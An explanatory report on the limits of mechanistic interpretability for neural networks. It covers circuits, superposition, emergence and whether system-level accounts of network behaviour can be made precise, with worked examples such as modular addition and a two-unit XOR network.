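# Limits of mechanistic explanation for neural networks, and whether system-level accounts can be made precise

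## What do mechanistic and system-level explanations of a neural network claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers can read every weight and every intermediate number in the calculation and still be unable to say why the network gives one answer rather than another.

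A mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behaviour identifies the parts involved, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations. Critics hold that some behaviour depends on properties of the whole network, or of many components jointly. An account based on such properties is a system-level account. Defenders of the field answer that talk about "the whole" is too vague to guide research. To judge between the two sides, readers need to know what each kind of explanation claims, which requires some knowledge of what a network consists of.

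### Parts, features and circuits

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each of a series of layers then adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token and uses these weights to add a mixture of their information to the stream. MLP neurons work at one position at a time. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

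Since heads and neurons all contribute by addition, the final state of the stream at a given position is a sum,

x_final = x_0 + Σ a_h + Σ m_n,

where x_0 is the token's initial vector, a_h is what head h adds and m_n is what neuron n adds. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) goes through the algebra. The formula looks as if it divided the network's behaviour into separate contributions, but each term depends on the stream as earlier layers left it. Take one head away and the terms that later heads and neurons add will change as well.

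A component is any unit into which a researcher divides a network for analysis. Heads, neurons and layers are the obvious candidates, but they are awkward ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if each neuron in an image classifier fired for only one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Many real neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in activation space (the space of all values that a layer's vector can take) that correspond to some property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that "feature" is also used for the property itself, such as "positive sentiment". Here, it means the direction.

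According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were often active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when features were rarely active, it represented more of them, with some interference between them. To recover features from superposition, researchers train a small auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

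*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines a circuit, roughly, as a subgraph of the network (some components and the connections between them) that implements a recognisable algorithm. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a further group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this circuit among the strongest evidence for mechanistic interpretability, together with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed last time. Both tasks are narrow, and *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent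 Failures?* observes that most of the field's successes are too.

Researchers establish a component's role by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove or overwrite the component's activity and see how the output changes. For example, they might replace a name-mover head's output with its average over many sentences. If the model then loses its preference for "Mary", the preference depended on that head. In an interchange intervention, they replace part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another. They might run the model on a version of the sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, record the activity of the heads thought to signal which name to suppress, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the heads do carry that signal, the model should now answer "John".

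A successful ablation shows that something in the component was needed, whereas an interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what the component's activity represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both in their account of when activity represents a property, which they adopt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must correlate with the property, removing the information must hurt the network's performance, and inserting the information from elsewhere must make the network mistake its input in a predictable way. A circuit that meets these conditions may still explain only part of the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is difficult to tell whether an identified computation suffices for a behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that jointly produce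 it.

### When an explanation counts as mechanistic

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi presented a definition at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society that is useful because it is explicit about what it excludes. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

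A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, the function from text to next-token probabilities. It doesn't cover the software around the network, which picks a token from those probabilities, calls tools, or runs several models together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations of that software "system-level". In this report, a system-level account is about properties of the network as a whole, so it would still be model-level in their terms.

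An ontic explanation refers to real entities within the model. The opposite kind helps people predict or picture a phenomenon through idealisations that may not correspond to anything in it. For example, someone might say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation puts causes and effects in the right order, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

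A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" does not qualify, because it mentions real things but leaves out the steps. Correlations, statements of purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and appeals to a general law do not qualify either. For example, saying that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated appeals to a law. A mechanistic explanation is that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, so they sit further apart on average.

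Falsifiable, finally, means that the explanation yields testable predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper, put it.

These conditions do not rule out system-level accounts outright. Williams and colleagues, following the philosophical literature, describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon, so an account can stress how parts interact and still be mechanistic. A mechanism spread over thousands of components could meet all four conditions. An account fails them if it summarises the network in a number that corresponds to none of its working parts, or if it connects such a number to behaviour by a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not fault such accounts and only want to reserve the label "mechanistic" for one kind of work.

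*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation more strictly, as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. Requiring the description to be localised would rule out, by definition, a mechanistic explanation of any behaviour that depends on the entire network. Part of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about what "mechanistic explanation" means, which experiments cannot settle.

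An explanation can satisfy a definition and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate values for each layer also match the network's. Even a perfect match does not guarantee insight. For any network, the complete record of its calculation on one input is available and amounts to a formal proof of the network's output on that input, but the record is far too long and too particular to teach anyone anything.

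### High-level is not the same as system-level

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing device has three levels of description. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal digits, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, gears or silicon carry out these steps. The paper also gives sample claims about a language model. At the computational level, the model can complete grammatical sentences. At the algorithmic level, it locates the subject, identifies the subject's grammatical number and then identifies the verb's. At the implementation level, a certain set of neurons encodes the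 subject's number.

The level of a description is how much detail it leaves out, whereas an explanation is system-level if the property it relies on belongs to the system as a whole. These are easy to confuse, and He et al. encourage the confusion when they say that the computational level concerns the whole system and that one should begin there because behaviour emerges from the organisation of neurons ("emerges" has several meanings, which need separate treatment). The claim that a model locates the subject first is high-level, since it mentions no weights, but it is also an ordinary mechanistic explanation if three attention heads carry out the three steps. Conversely, the sum of the squares of all the weights is a property of the entire network, described in the lowest-level terms available. The statement "the model can complete grammatical sentences" also describes the whole network,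 but it only names the behaviour that needs explaining.

Williams and colleagues make a related point with examples from biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger process and can itself be explained by ion channels. No single level is uniquely mechanistic. The theory of causal abstraction addresses a further question, whether a network really carries out a proposed high-level algorithm, by comparing interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network.

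### Two explanations of one behaviour

Small networks that do modular addition show the contrast. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 7 is 4. A network trained on part of the addition table may first memorise that part and fail on every other sum. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumps, which researchers call grokking. The behaviour to explain is that the network correctly answers sums it was not trained on.

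Nanda and colleagues explained it in 2023 by naming a circuit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the result as a case of a network solving a simple task in a way that people understood only in retrospect. In outline, the network places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w is a multiple of 2π/p and p is the modulus, and holds the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs through the identity

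cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine, and gives each candidate answer c a score that grows with cos(w(a + b − c)). That cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The network does this for several values of w at once and adds up the scores.

For this explanation to be correct, the cosines and sines must be present in the activations, and particular components must multiply them. Deleting the relevant values of w must also ruin the network's answers, while deleting other values must not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the modular-arithmetic work as an example of an explanation that one might consider explanatorily faithful.

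Varma and colleagues, also in 2023, explained the same behaviour in terms of efficiency. They suppose that a network can hold both a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger output scores for the same overall size of weights. Training procedures commonly penalise large weights, so in the long run they favour the generalising circuit, even if it takes longer to form. Efficiency is a property of many weights jointly, which makes this a system-level account in the sense used here. The account can be given without knowing any of the steps the generalising circuit carries out. It does require that efficiency be measurable, that the generalising circuit score higher on it, and that changing the weight penalty or the amount of training data shift the outcome in a direction that can be stated beforehand.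 Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify the explanation as non-ontic because it works through a hypothesised metric.

The two accounts are compatible. The circuit explains how the trained network adds, and the efficiency account explains why training produces a network that adds instead of one that looks answers up. A researcher needs the circuit to repair a particular wrong answer, but its trigonometric identities are little help in working out how much data a network must see before it generalises. The efficiency account would also apply to other tasks that can be solved either by lookup or by a general method, where the circuit would be of no use.

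### Five tests of precision

The efficiency account suggests that a system-level explanation can be specific enough to be wrong. Naming a circuit does not guarantee this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) produced apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Both kinds of explanation therefore need a standard, and the field has not agreed on one for system-level accounts. The five tests below were devised for this report and draw on what interpretability researchers already require of circuits. An account counts as precise to the extent that it passes them.

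1. A procedure that researchers can run on the network defines the account's variables. If a behaviour supposedly depends on how "integrated" a network is, there has to be a recipe that takes weights and activations and returns a value, and two groups who follow it should get the same value. The recipe has to include the scale and the metric, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that both are the interpreter's choices and that the network does not supply them.

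2. The account predicts something that could fail. In *Evaluating Explanations*, precision is the log-probability that an explanation can expect to give to the data if the explanation is true. An explanation scores well when it concentrates its bets on a few possible observations and rules out the rest. "Complex behaviour arises from complex interactions" rules out nothing.

3. It says what an intervention would do. Shark attacks may predict ice-cream sales very well, because hot weather lies behind both, but fewer sharks would not mean fewer ices. The author of a system-level account should be able to name a change to the network that would alter the global property, and the change in behaviour that would follow.

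4. It fails on controls, such as a network with random weights that has had no training. Such a network has the same architecture and the same number of parts, and cannot do the task. If a measure of global organisation comes out the same for it, the measure reflects the architecture or the measuring procedure, and it cannot explain what the trained network has learned to do.

5. It tells researchers something that a list of components does not. Sharkey and colleagues give an idea of what this might be. Sparse autoencoders deliver what they call a "bag of features", with no information about how the features lie relative to one another, yet that arrangement seems to reflect relations of meaning and function. An account of the arrangement could say why a network treats two features alike when descriptions of each feature on its own would not. If the same information is already in the list,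 the system-level account is a paraphrase.

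## Does emergence put a property beyond mechanistic explanation?

Whether emergence puts a property beyond mechanistic explanation depends on what "emergent" means. Critics of mechanistic interpretability often call the behaviour of large networks emergent and conclude that no inventory of parts could explain it. In one common sense, though, a property is emergent if it depends on how a system's parts fit together, and mechanistic explanations are meant to account for such properties. Properties that are emergent in a much stronger sense cannot be explained mechanistically, but there is no reason to think that any of them affects what a neural network outputs.

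### Organisation belongs to the mechanism

*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) discusses the "new mechanists", a movement in the philosophy of science whose members include William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden and Peter Machamer. They all think of a mechanism as more than a collection of parts. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as organised entities and activities that produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. The neurons must also lie close enough together for the molecules to cross the gap, and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right speed. A description that omitted these facts would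 not explain the signal.

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two strategies for finding a mechanism. Decomposition divides what the whole system does into a few simpler functions that would jointly produce it. Localisation then assigns each function to a component, which may be spread over several places. A biochemist studying fermentation might suppose that sugar turns into alcohol through a series of reactions, and then look for the enzyme that catalyses each one. Localisation is easy to get wrong. If a radio hums when someone takes out a resistor, it does not follow that the resistor's function is to suppress hum. To know its function, one has to know what it contributes while the radio is working normally.

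Both strategies assume that the functions interact only a little. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, made this assumption more precise with the notion of a nearly decomposable system. In such a system, each subsystem's short-run behaviour is roughly independent of the others', and its long-run behaviour depends on them only in aggregate. In an office building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the air temperature within a room evens out in minutes, whereas differences between rooms take hours to fade, and over those hours only the average temperature next door matters. If the state x of a system changes according to dx/dt = Ax, the system is nearly decomposable when the large entries of the matrix A form blocks along its diagonal, one for each subsystem, and the entries outside the blocks are small. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed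 measuring the strength of interactions within subsystems relative to those between them. Bechtel and Richardson point out that this measure would estimate the error in predictions that treat the system as decomposable.

Simon had an argument for expecting this structure in nature. He compared two watchmakers who are often interrupted while building watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and continues in this way until the watch is complete. The other's watch falls apart if he stops before all 1,000 parts are in place. If an interruption comes at one step in a hundred, the first finishes a unit of ten without interruption about 90% of the time, while the second finishes a watch about 0.004% of the time. Evolution should likewise favour organisms made of stable subassemblies. However, as Bechtel and Richardson report, Wimsatt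 and the biologist Richard Levins objected that parts can specialise and adapt to each other after they have combined, which makes the system less decomposable over time. Simon's argument has even less force for neural networks, because the usual training procedure adjusts all the weights together in many small steps, and pausing it does not undo the earlier steps.

Parts that have adapted to each other may form what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. In a component system, which is simpler, each part behaves according to its own nature, and the organisation determines only what the parts do together. In an integrated system, the organisation also helps to determine what each part does, for instance when the parts correct one another through feedback. A biologist who studied a mitochondrion without the cell around it would misunderstand its function. Decomposing an integrated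 system therefore gives wrong answers, although these can be informative. In the early twentieth century, biochemists such as Neuberg and Thunberg described cell metabolism as a linear chain of reactions. The discovery of coenzymes and their function showed that this was far too simple, and biochemists went on to describe a more interconnected mechanism.

Integration does make explanation harder. Suppose a geneticist wants to predict the make-up of a population from ten genes with two variants each. If the genes are inherited independently, she can follow each gene separately and needs about twenty frequencies. If they are linked, she has to follow all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of variants. The number doubles with each additional gene, so a system can be entirely mechanistic and still too complex for anyone to work through.

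### A network that is more than the sum of its parts

Wimsatt gave a precise meaning to the saying that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. He starts from the opposite case, the aggregative property. Bechtel and Richardson summarise his four conditions for one:

1. Exchanging parts for one another makes no difference.
2. Adding or removing parts leaves the property qualitatively the same.
3. Taking the system apart and putting it together differently makes no difference.
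4. The parts do not help or inhibit one another.

The mass of a pile of bricks meets all four conditions. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) calls a property emergent if it fails one or more of them.

A network with two hidden units is enough to see how this works. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

h1 = relu(x1 + x2), h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2.

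Its output y is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on and the second detects whether both are, so neither computes XOR. No single unit relu(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) could, whatever its weights. It would need w1 + b = 1 and w2 + b = 1 to output 1 when only one input is on, and b ≤ 0 to output 0 when neither is. Adding the two equations gives w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, so when both inputs are on the unit would output at least 2 instead of 0.

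The table shows the network's output alongside three rearrangements of the same kinds of part.

| Inputs on | h1 | h2 | Network: h1 − 2h2 | Units exchanged: h2 − 2h1 | Extra copy of h1: 2h1 − 2h2 | Units in series: relu(h1 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

Exchanging the units destroys XOR, so the property fails the first condition. Adding an extra copy of h1 makes the network detect whether any input is on, so the property fails the second. Connecting the units in series, so that the second takes the first's output as its input, makes the network detect whether both inputs are on, so the property fails the third. It fails the fourth because h2 is inhibitory and cancels h1's contribution when both inputs are on.

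Computing XOR is therefore emergent in Wimsatt's sense, yet the network's mechanism explains it completely. One hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, the other (h2) detects when both are on, and the output subtracts twice the second unit's value from the first's. This explanation also correctly predicts that if h2 is held at zero, the network outputs 2 when both inputs are on.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, makes the same point with an electronic oscillator. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor do not oscillate by themselves, but a circuit that connects them with a voltage source in the right way does, and we can use circuit theory to derive its frequency from the properties of the parts. He argues that defining emergence as a failure of reduction, as many philosophers do, excludes too many central examples. In his view, emergent properties are common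 in mechanistic explanations.

The sum of the squared weights, by contrast, is a property of the whole network but is not emergent. It is 9 here, and rewiring the units with the same weights would not change it. A system-level account can therefore depend partly on an aggregative property, as the efficiency account of modular addition depends on the size of the weights.

Whether a whole exceeds the sum of its parts also depends on how one divides it. If the two inputs count as the parts, their effects do not add up, because each alone produces an output of 1 but together they produce 0. If the hidden units count as the parts, their contributions to the output add up exactly, since 2 − 2 = 0. For this reason, Wimsatt suggests using his conditions to choose between decompositions. A network may be more than the sum of its neurons without being more than the sum of some better choice of components.

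The XOR network is an easy case in that neither hidden unit receives the other's output, so one can study each unit alone and then how they are wired together. Levins called such systems composed and compared them to an engineer's circuit. He distinguished them from evolved systems, whose parts have developed together and may not be obviously separable. Large networks could well be closer to evolved systems, since what a late component does depends on what earlier ones have added to the residual stream.

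### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers usually require emergence to involve more than organisation. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) says the notion is inspired by cases where higher-level things depend on configurations of lower-level ones, yet also seem partly autonomous in what they are and what they cause. It is hard to see how something could be both dependent and autonomous. Weak and strong emergence differ in how much autonomy the whole has.

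Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence is more modest. A property is weakly emergent if the parts and their interactions determine it, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles. The rules determine every step, but the only known way to find that number is to run them.

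Strong emergence means that the whole has properties or causal powers that could not be deduced from its parts and their interactions, even with unlimited computing power. A strongly emergent property would by definition have no mechanistic explanation. It is hard to see how such a property could influence a neural network's behaviour. The weights and the input determine the network's output probabilities by arithmetic that anyone can repeat on another machine, apart from small rounding differences. If the whole had additional power over the output, the arithmetic would at some point give the wrong result, and nobody has observed this. One could still suppose that a network has a strongly emergent property with no influence on its outputs, and some might say this of conscious experience, but such a property would not explain any behaviour.

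Weak emergence is compatible with mechanism, since a simulation follows the mechanism step by step. What it excludes is a short explanation. The XOR network isn't weakly emergent, because a table with three rows covers everything it does. For a large language model, running the network is usually the only known way to find out exactly what it will output, but that may reflect the state of research more than the network itself. Suppose that someone received the weights of the modular-addition network without knowing its task. At first, they would have to run it to learn any answer. Once they had found the trigonometric circuit, they could predict the answers by clock arithmetic. To call a behaviour weakly emergent is to claim that no such shortcut exists, which a single discovery could refute and which is very difficult to prove. (The theory of computational irreducibility deals with cases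 in which there may truly be no shortcut.)

### Emergence as a predictive coarse-graining

Complexity scientists tend to value emergence for nearly the opposite reason, because it makes shortcuts possible. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, illustrate this with fluids. To describe water molecule by molecule, one has to track the position and momentum of each, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These quantities form a coarse-graining, a map that groups many detailed states into one. For Krakauer and colleagues, a claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-graining that shortens the description of the system and still predicts what it will do. The coarse variables must also screen off the details, which means that someone who knows them gains nothing for the prediction by learning the details as well.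 If x is the detailed state and z = g(x) the coarse one, this condition says that

P(z at the next step | z now, x now) = P(z at the next step | z now).

The count h1 in the XOR network is a small example. Knowing that exactly one input is on is enough to predict the output, and knowing which one does not improve the prediction.

Krakauer and colleagues give five conditions and say the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. They also assess the evidence that neural networks meet these conditions.

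| Condition | What it involves | Their assessment for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more generic components produces a new organisation with a shorter description | One candidate: a study in which syntactic structure formed inside a language model as its test loss fell |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change, like a phase transition, brings a new organisation | Persuasive work on a convolutional network whose weight statistics changed form where its test loss peaked |
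| Compression | The system makes use of compressed internal representations | A possible case in a model trained on moves of the board game Othello |
| Novel bases | The system finds an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Little known for language models |
| Generalisation | Capabilities from one task help to solve different ones | Some evidence, but many claimed abilities later proved fragile |

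The Othello case shows how demanding these conditions are. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergent, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compressed than it first appeared. They also say there is only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to predict moves, although in the same paragraph they describe it as causally relevant. The paper sets no thresholds for how much shorter a description has to be, or how accurate its predictions, so two researchers could agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether a network meets the conditions.

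Krakauer and colleagues distinguish knowledge-out systems from knowledge-in systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as those studied in physics and chemistry, complex structure arises from many near-identical parts following simple rules. Knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, take in knowledge from a complex environment, which adjusts each part individually. An impressive ability in a knowledge-in system may therefore simply reflect what went into it. In the extreme case, training could fit a network to every detail of its data, and the network would perform well without an internal coarse-grained model. They conclude that good performance alone cannot establish emergence in a language model. Researchers have to identify the global property and the local mechanism that produces it. Biologists have done this for flocking. Each bird keeps its distance, aligns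 with its neighbours and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. Emergence in this sense is therefore a reason to do mechanistic research.

They are sceptical about emergence in language models. They consider the claims that abilities improve sharply with scale, that models acquire abilities nobody trained them for, and that models form internal models of the world. They find the evidence for these claims provocative, especially for the last, but incomplete. They are even more sceptical about emergent intelligence, which they define as solving a wide range of problems with a few compact, reusable concepts. Doing a task well is not enough, since a calculator does arithmetic better than people do and is not considered intelligent for it.

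In research on language models, however, "emergent" has mostly described abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that one could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues used the word this way in 2022. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. A score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right independently with probability 0.5 scores about 0.1%. At 0.8 it scores 11%, and at 0.95 it scores 60%. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the dispute and find that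 smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all.

Neither outcome would settle whether mechanistic explanation is possible. A circuit that needs three steps may produce nothing useful until the third is in place, and the resulting jump in performance would have an ordinary mechanistic explanation. Berti and colleagues instead adopt the standard of Krakauer and colleagues. They ask whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks an ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. Researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued in this way.

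### Are some explanations not mechanistic?

Some explanations seem to work without identifying what the parts do, which poses a separate challenge to mechanism. For example, in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler explained why nobody could take a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Whenever walkers pass through a piece of land, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So every piece of land except those where the walk starts and ends must have an even number of bridges, but all four of Königsberg's had an odd number. This is a topological explanation, since it depends only on which pieces of land the bridges connect.

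Transformers provide a similar example. In most language models, attention heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so information cannot flow from a word to the positions before it. This explains why such a model cannot use the end of a sentence to revise what it has computed at the beginning. The explanation holds for every setting of the weights, so it does not depend on what any particular head has learned.

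Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that mathematical models of the brain explain a phenomenon only to the extent that they map onto a mechanism, with variables corresponding to components or activities and dependencies between variables corresponding to causal relations. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) treat this as part of a broader view, which they reject, that every explanation of a biological system must ultimately rest on a mechanistic one. They argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation and that both fail in some explanations in systems neuroscience, so mechanists must either broaden their notion of mechanistic explanation to cover these cases or accept them as counterexamples. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies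 in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, adds that most complex biological systems have features that violate both strategies, such as sensitivity to context and system-wide constraints.

Anderson, a philosopher of cognitive science, develops the idea of a constraint further. Some cells in the retina have branches that respond to motion in a particular direction. He argues that surrounding structures, which are not parts of the branch, help make this function possible, and he calls such influences enabling constraints. A mechanist could reply by counting the surroundings as part of the mechanism. Wimsatt recommends this move whenever a property depends on context, but admits that the original explanation has then failed and that only an explanation of the larger system succeeds. Anderson accepts the usual mechanistic framework for a brain that is nearly decomposable, but he thinks of the brain as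 a network of cross-cutting hierarchies that influence one another in every direction.

Even if he is right about the brain, decomposition need not fail. The philosophical paper *Getting over Atomism* criticises "holist inferences", arguments that go from context-sensitivity, dynamic interaction or dependence on a network to the failure of mechanistic explanation. For example, an artificial unit might signal the subject of a sentence in statements and the topic in questions. It would have no single function, but researchers could still describe both functions and say when each applies. Context may even help with decomposition. According to *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024), cell biologists often begin with the boundaries and surroundings of a cellular process and use them to guide their search for molecular parts. Holists would have a stronger case if they could show that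 a part's function changes so often, and depends on so much else, that a description of it would be as long as a description of the entire system.

Silberstein and Chemero's dilemma is partly about what "mechanism" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for a mechanism, so the notion can be stretched. But if any account of organisation counts as mechanistic, the claim that all explanations are mechanistic becomes trivial.

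If a mechanistic explanation has to describe what each part does, the explanation from the transformer's missing paths is at most a fragment of one. Kaplan and Craver could fairly answer that the missing paths are a real feature of the network's organisation, and that adding them would change what the model can do. Both sides can accept this. The explanation can leave out what the heads do because it would be true whatever they did, so the example has nothing to do with emergence. But this kind of explanation covers only what a network cannot do. Topology alone cannot explain what training has added, because a model with random weights has the same missing paths as a trained one.

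### The mechanist strategy applied to AI

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend the mechanist approach because they want to understand AI systems as a whole. They criticize the common practice of explaining one decision at a time. One popular method does this by fitting a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered most for a classification. They argue that no number of such explanations reveals how a system works or how it will behave in new situations. They give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important does not explain why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

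Their main case is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Olah and colleagues studied a circuit for detecting curves. The researchers sorted the neurons of the early layers into families according to what they respond to, then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors. They found that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. To check whether the neurons only recognised certain curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images, and the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to match the proposed design, and its responses closely resembled the original's. This last step, which philosophers call recomposition, is strong evidence because it tests the organisation as well as the parts.

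The vocabulary of mechanism applies to software with some strain. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to image classifiers. The neurons and filters are the entities, their operations are the activities, and the run ends when the network assigns probabilities to the classes. He concedes that it may be unclear how a network's structures count as entities, and assumes that they are abstractions of parts of the physical hardware. But interpretability researchers can intervene on a neuron without knowing which chip it runs on, so their experiments do not depend on that assumption.

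Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that large models, such as GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, are too complex for this approach. They reply that nobody needs to examine each parameter, since the same patterns recur throughout a network and fairly abstract descriptions are often enough. The curve circuit supports their reply, because its more than 50,000 parameters carry out an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. But that circuit is only one part of an image classifier, confined to the first five layers. Language models have been harder to describe so briefly. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who found that, even in relatively simple contexts, a faithful description of a model's mechanisms seemed to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

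## Does understanding the parts add up to understanding the whole?

Researchers could describe every node of a network's causal graph and still not understand the network. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues this from his own knowledge of computers. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code and a compiler for a language such as Python, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. He therefore understands all the low-level pieces and how they connect, yet he doesn't understand what goes on inside a trained network. He concludes that interpretability is not composable, meaning that a system made of interpretable pieces, connected in a way people understand, is not necessarily interpretable.

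This matters for any plan to hire, say, ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. Wentworth argues that the more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in putting the results together. For example, watching every logic gate in a computer for suspicious activity could do almost nothing to stop a malicious program.

His example is sound, but it shows less than it seems to. The inventory includes the program that trains the network but not the weights that training produces. With the weights, he could calculate the network's output on any input, but he would still lack a short description of its behaviour. He would know the formula for each neuron without knowing what the neuron contributes to the task. The ten thousand researchers would be trying to find out what each neuron contributes, so the transistor example is a weaker objection to their work than to the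 view that generic knowledge of neurons is enough.

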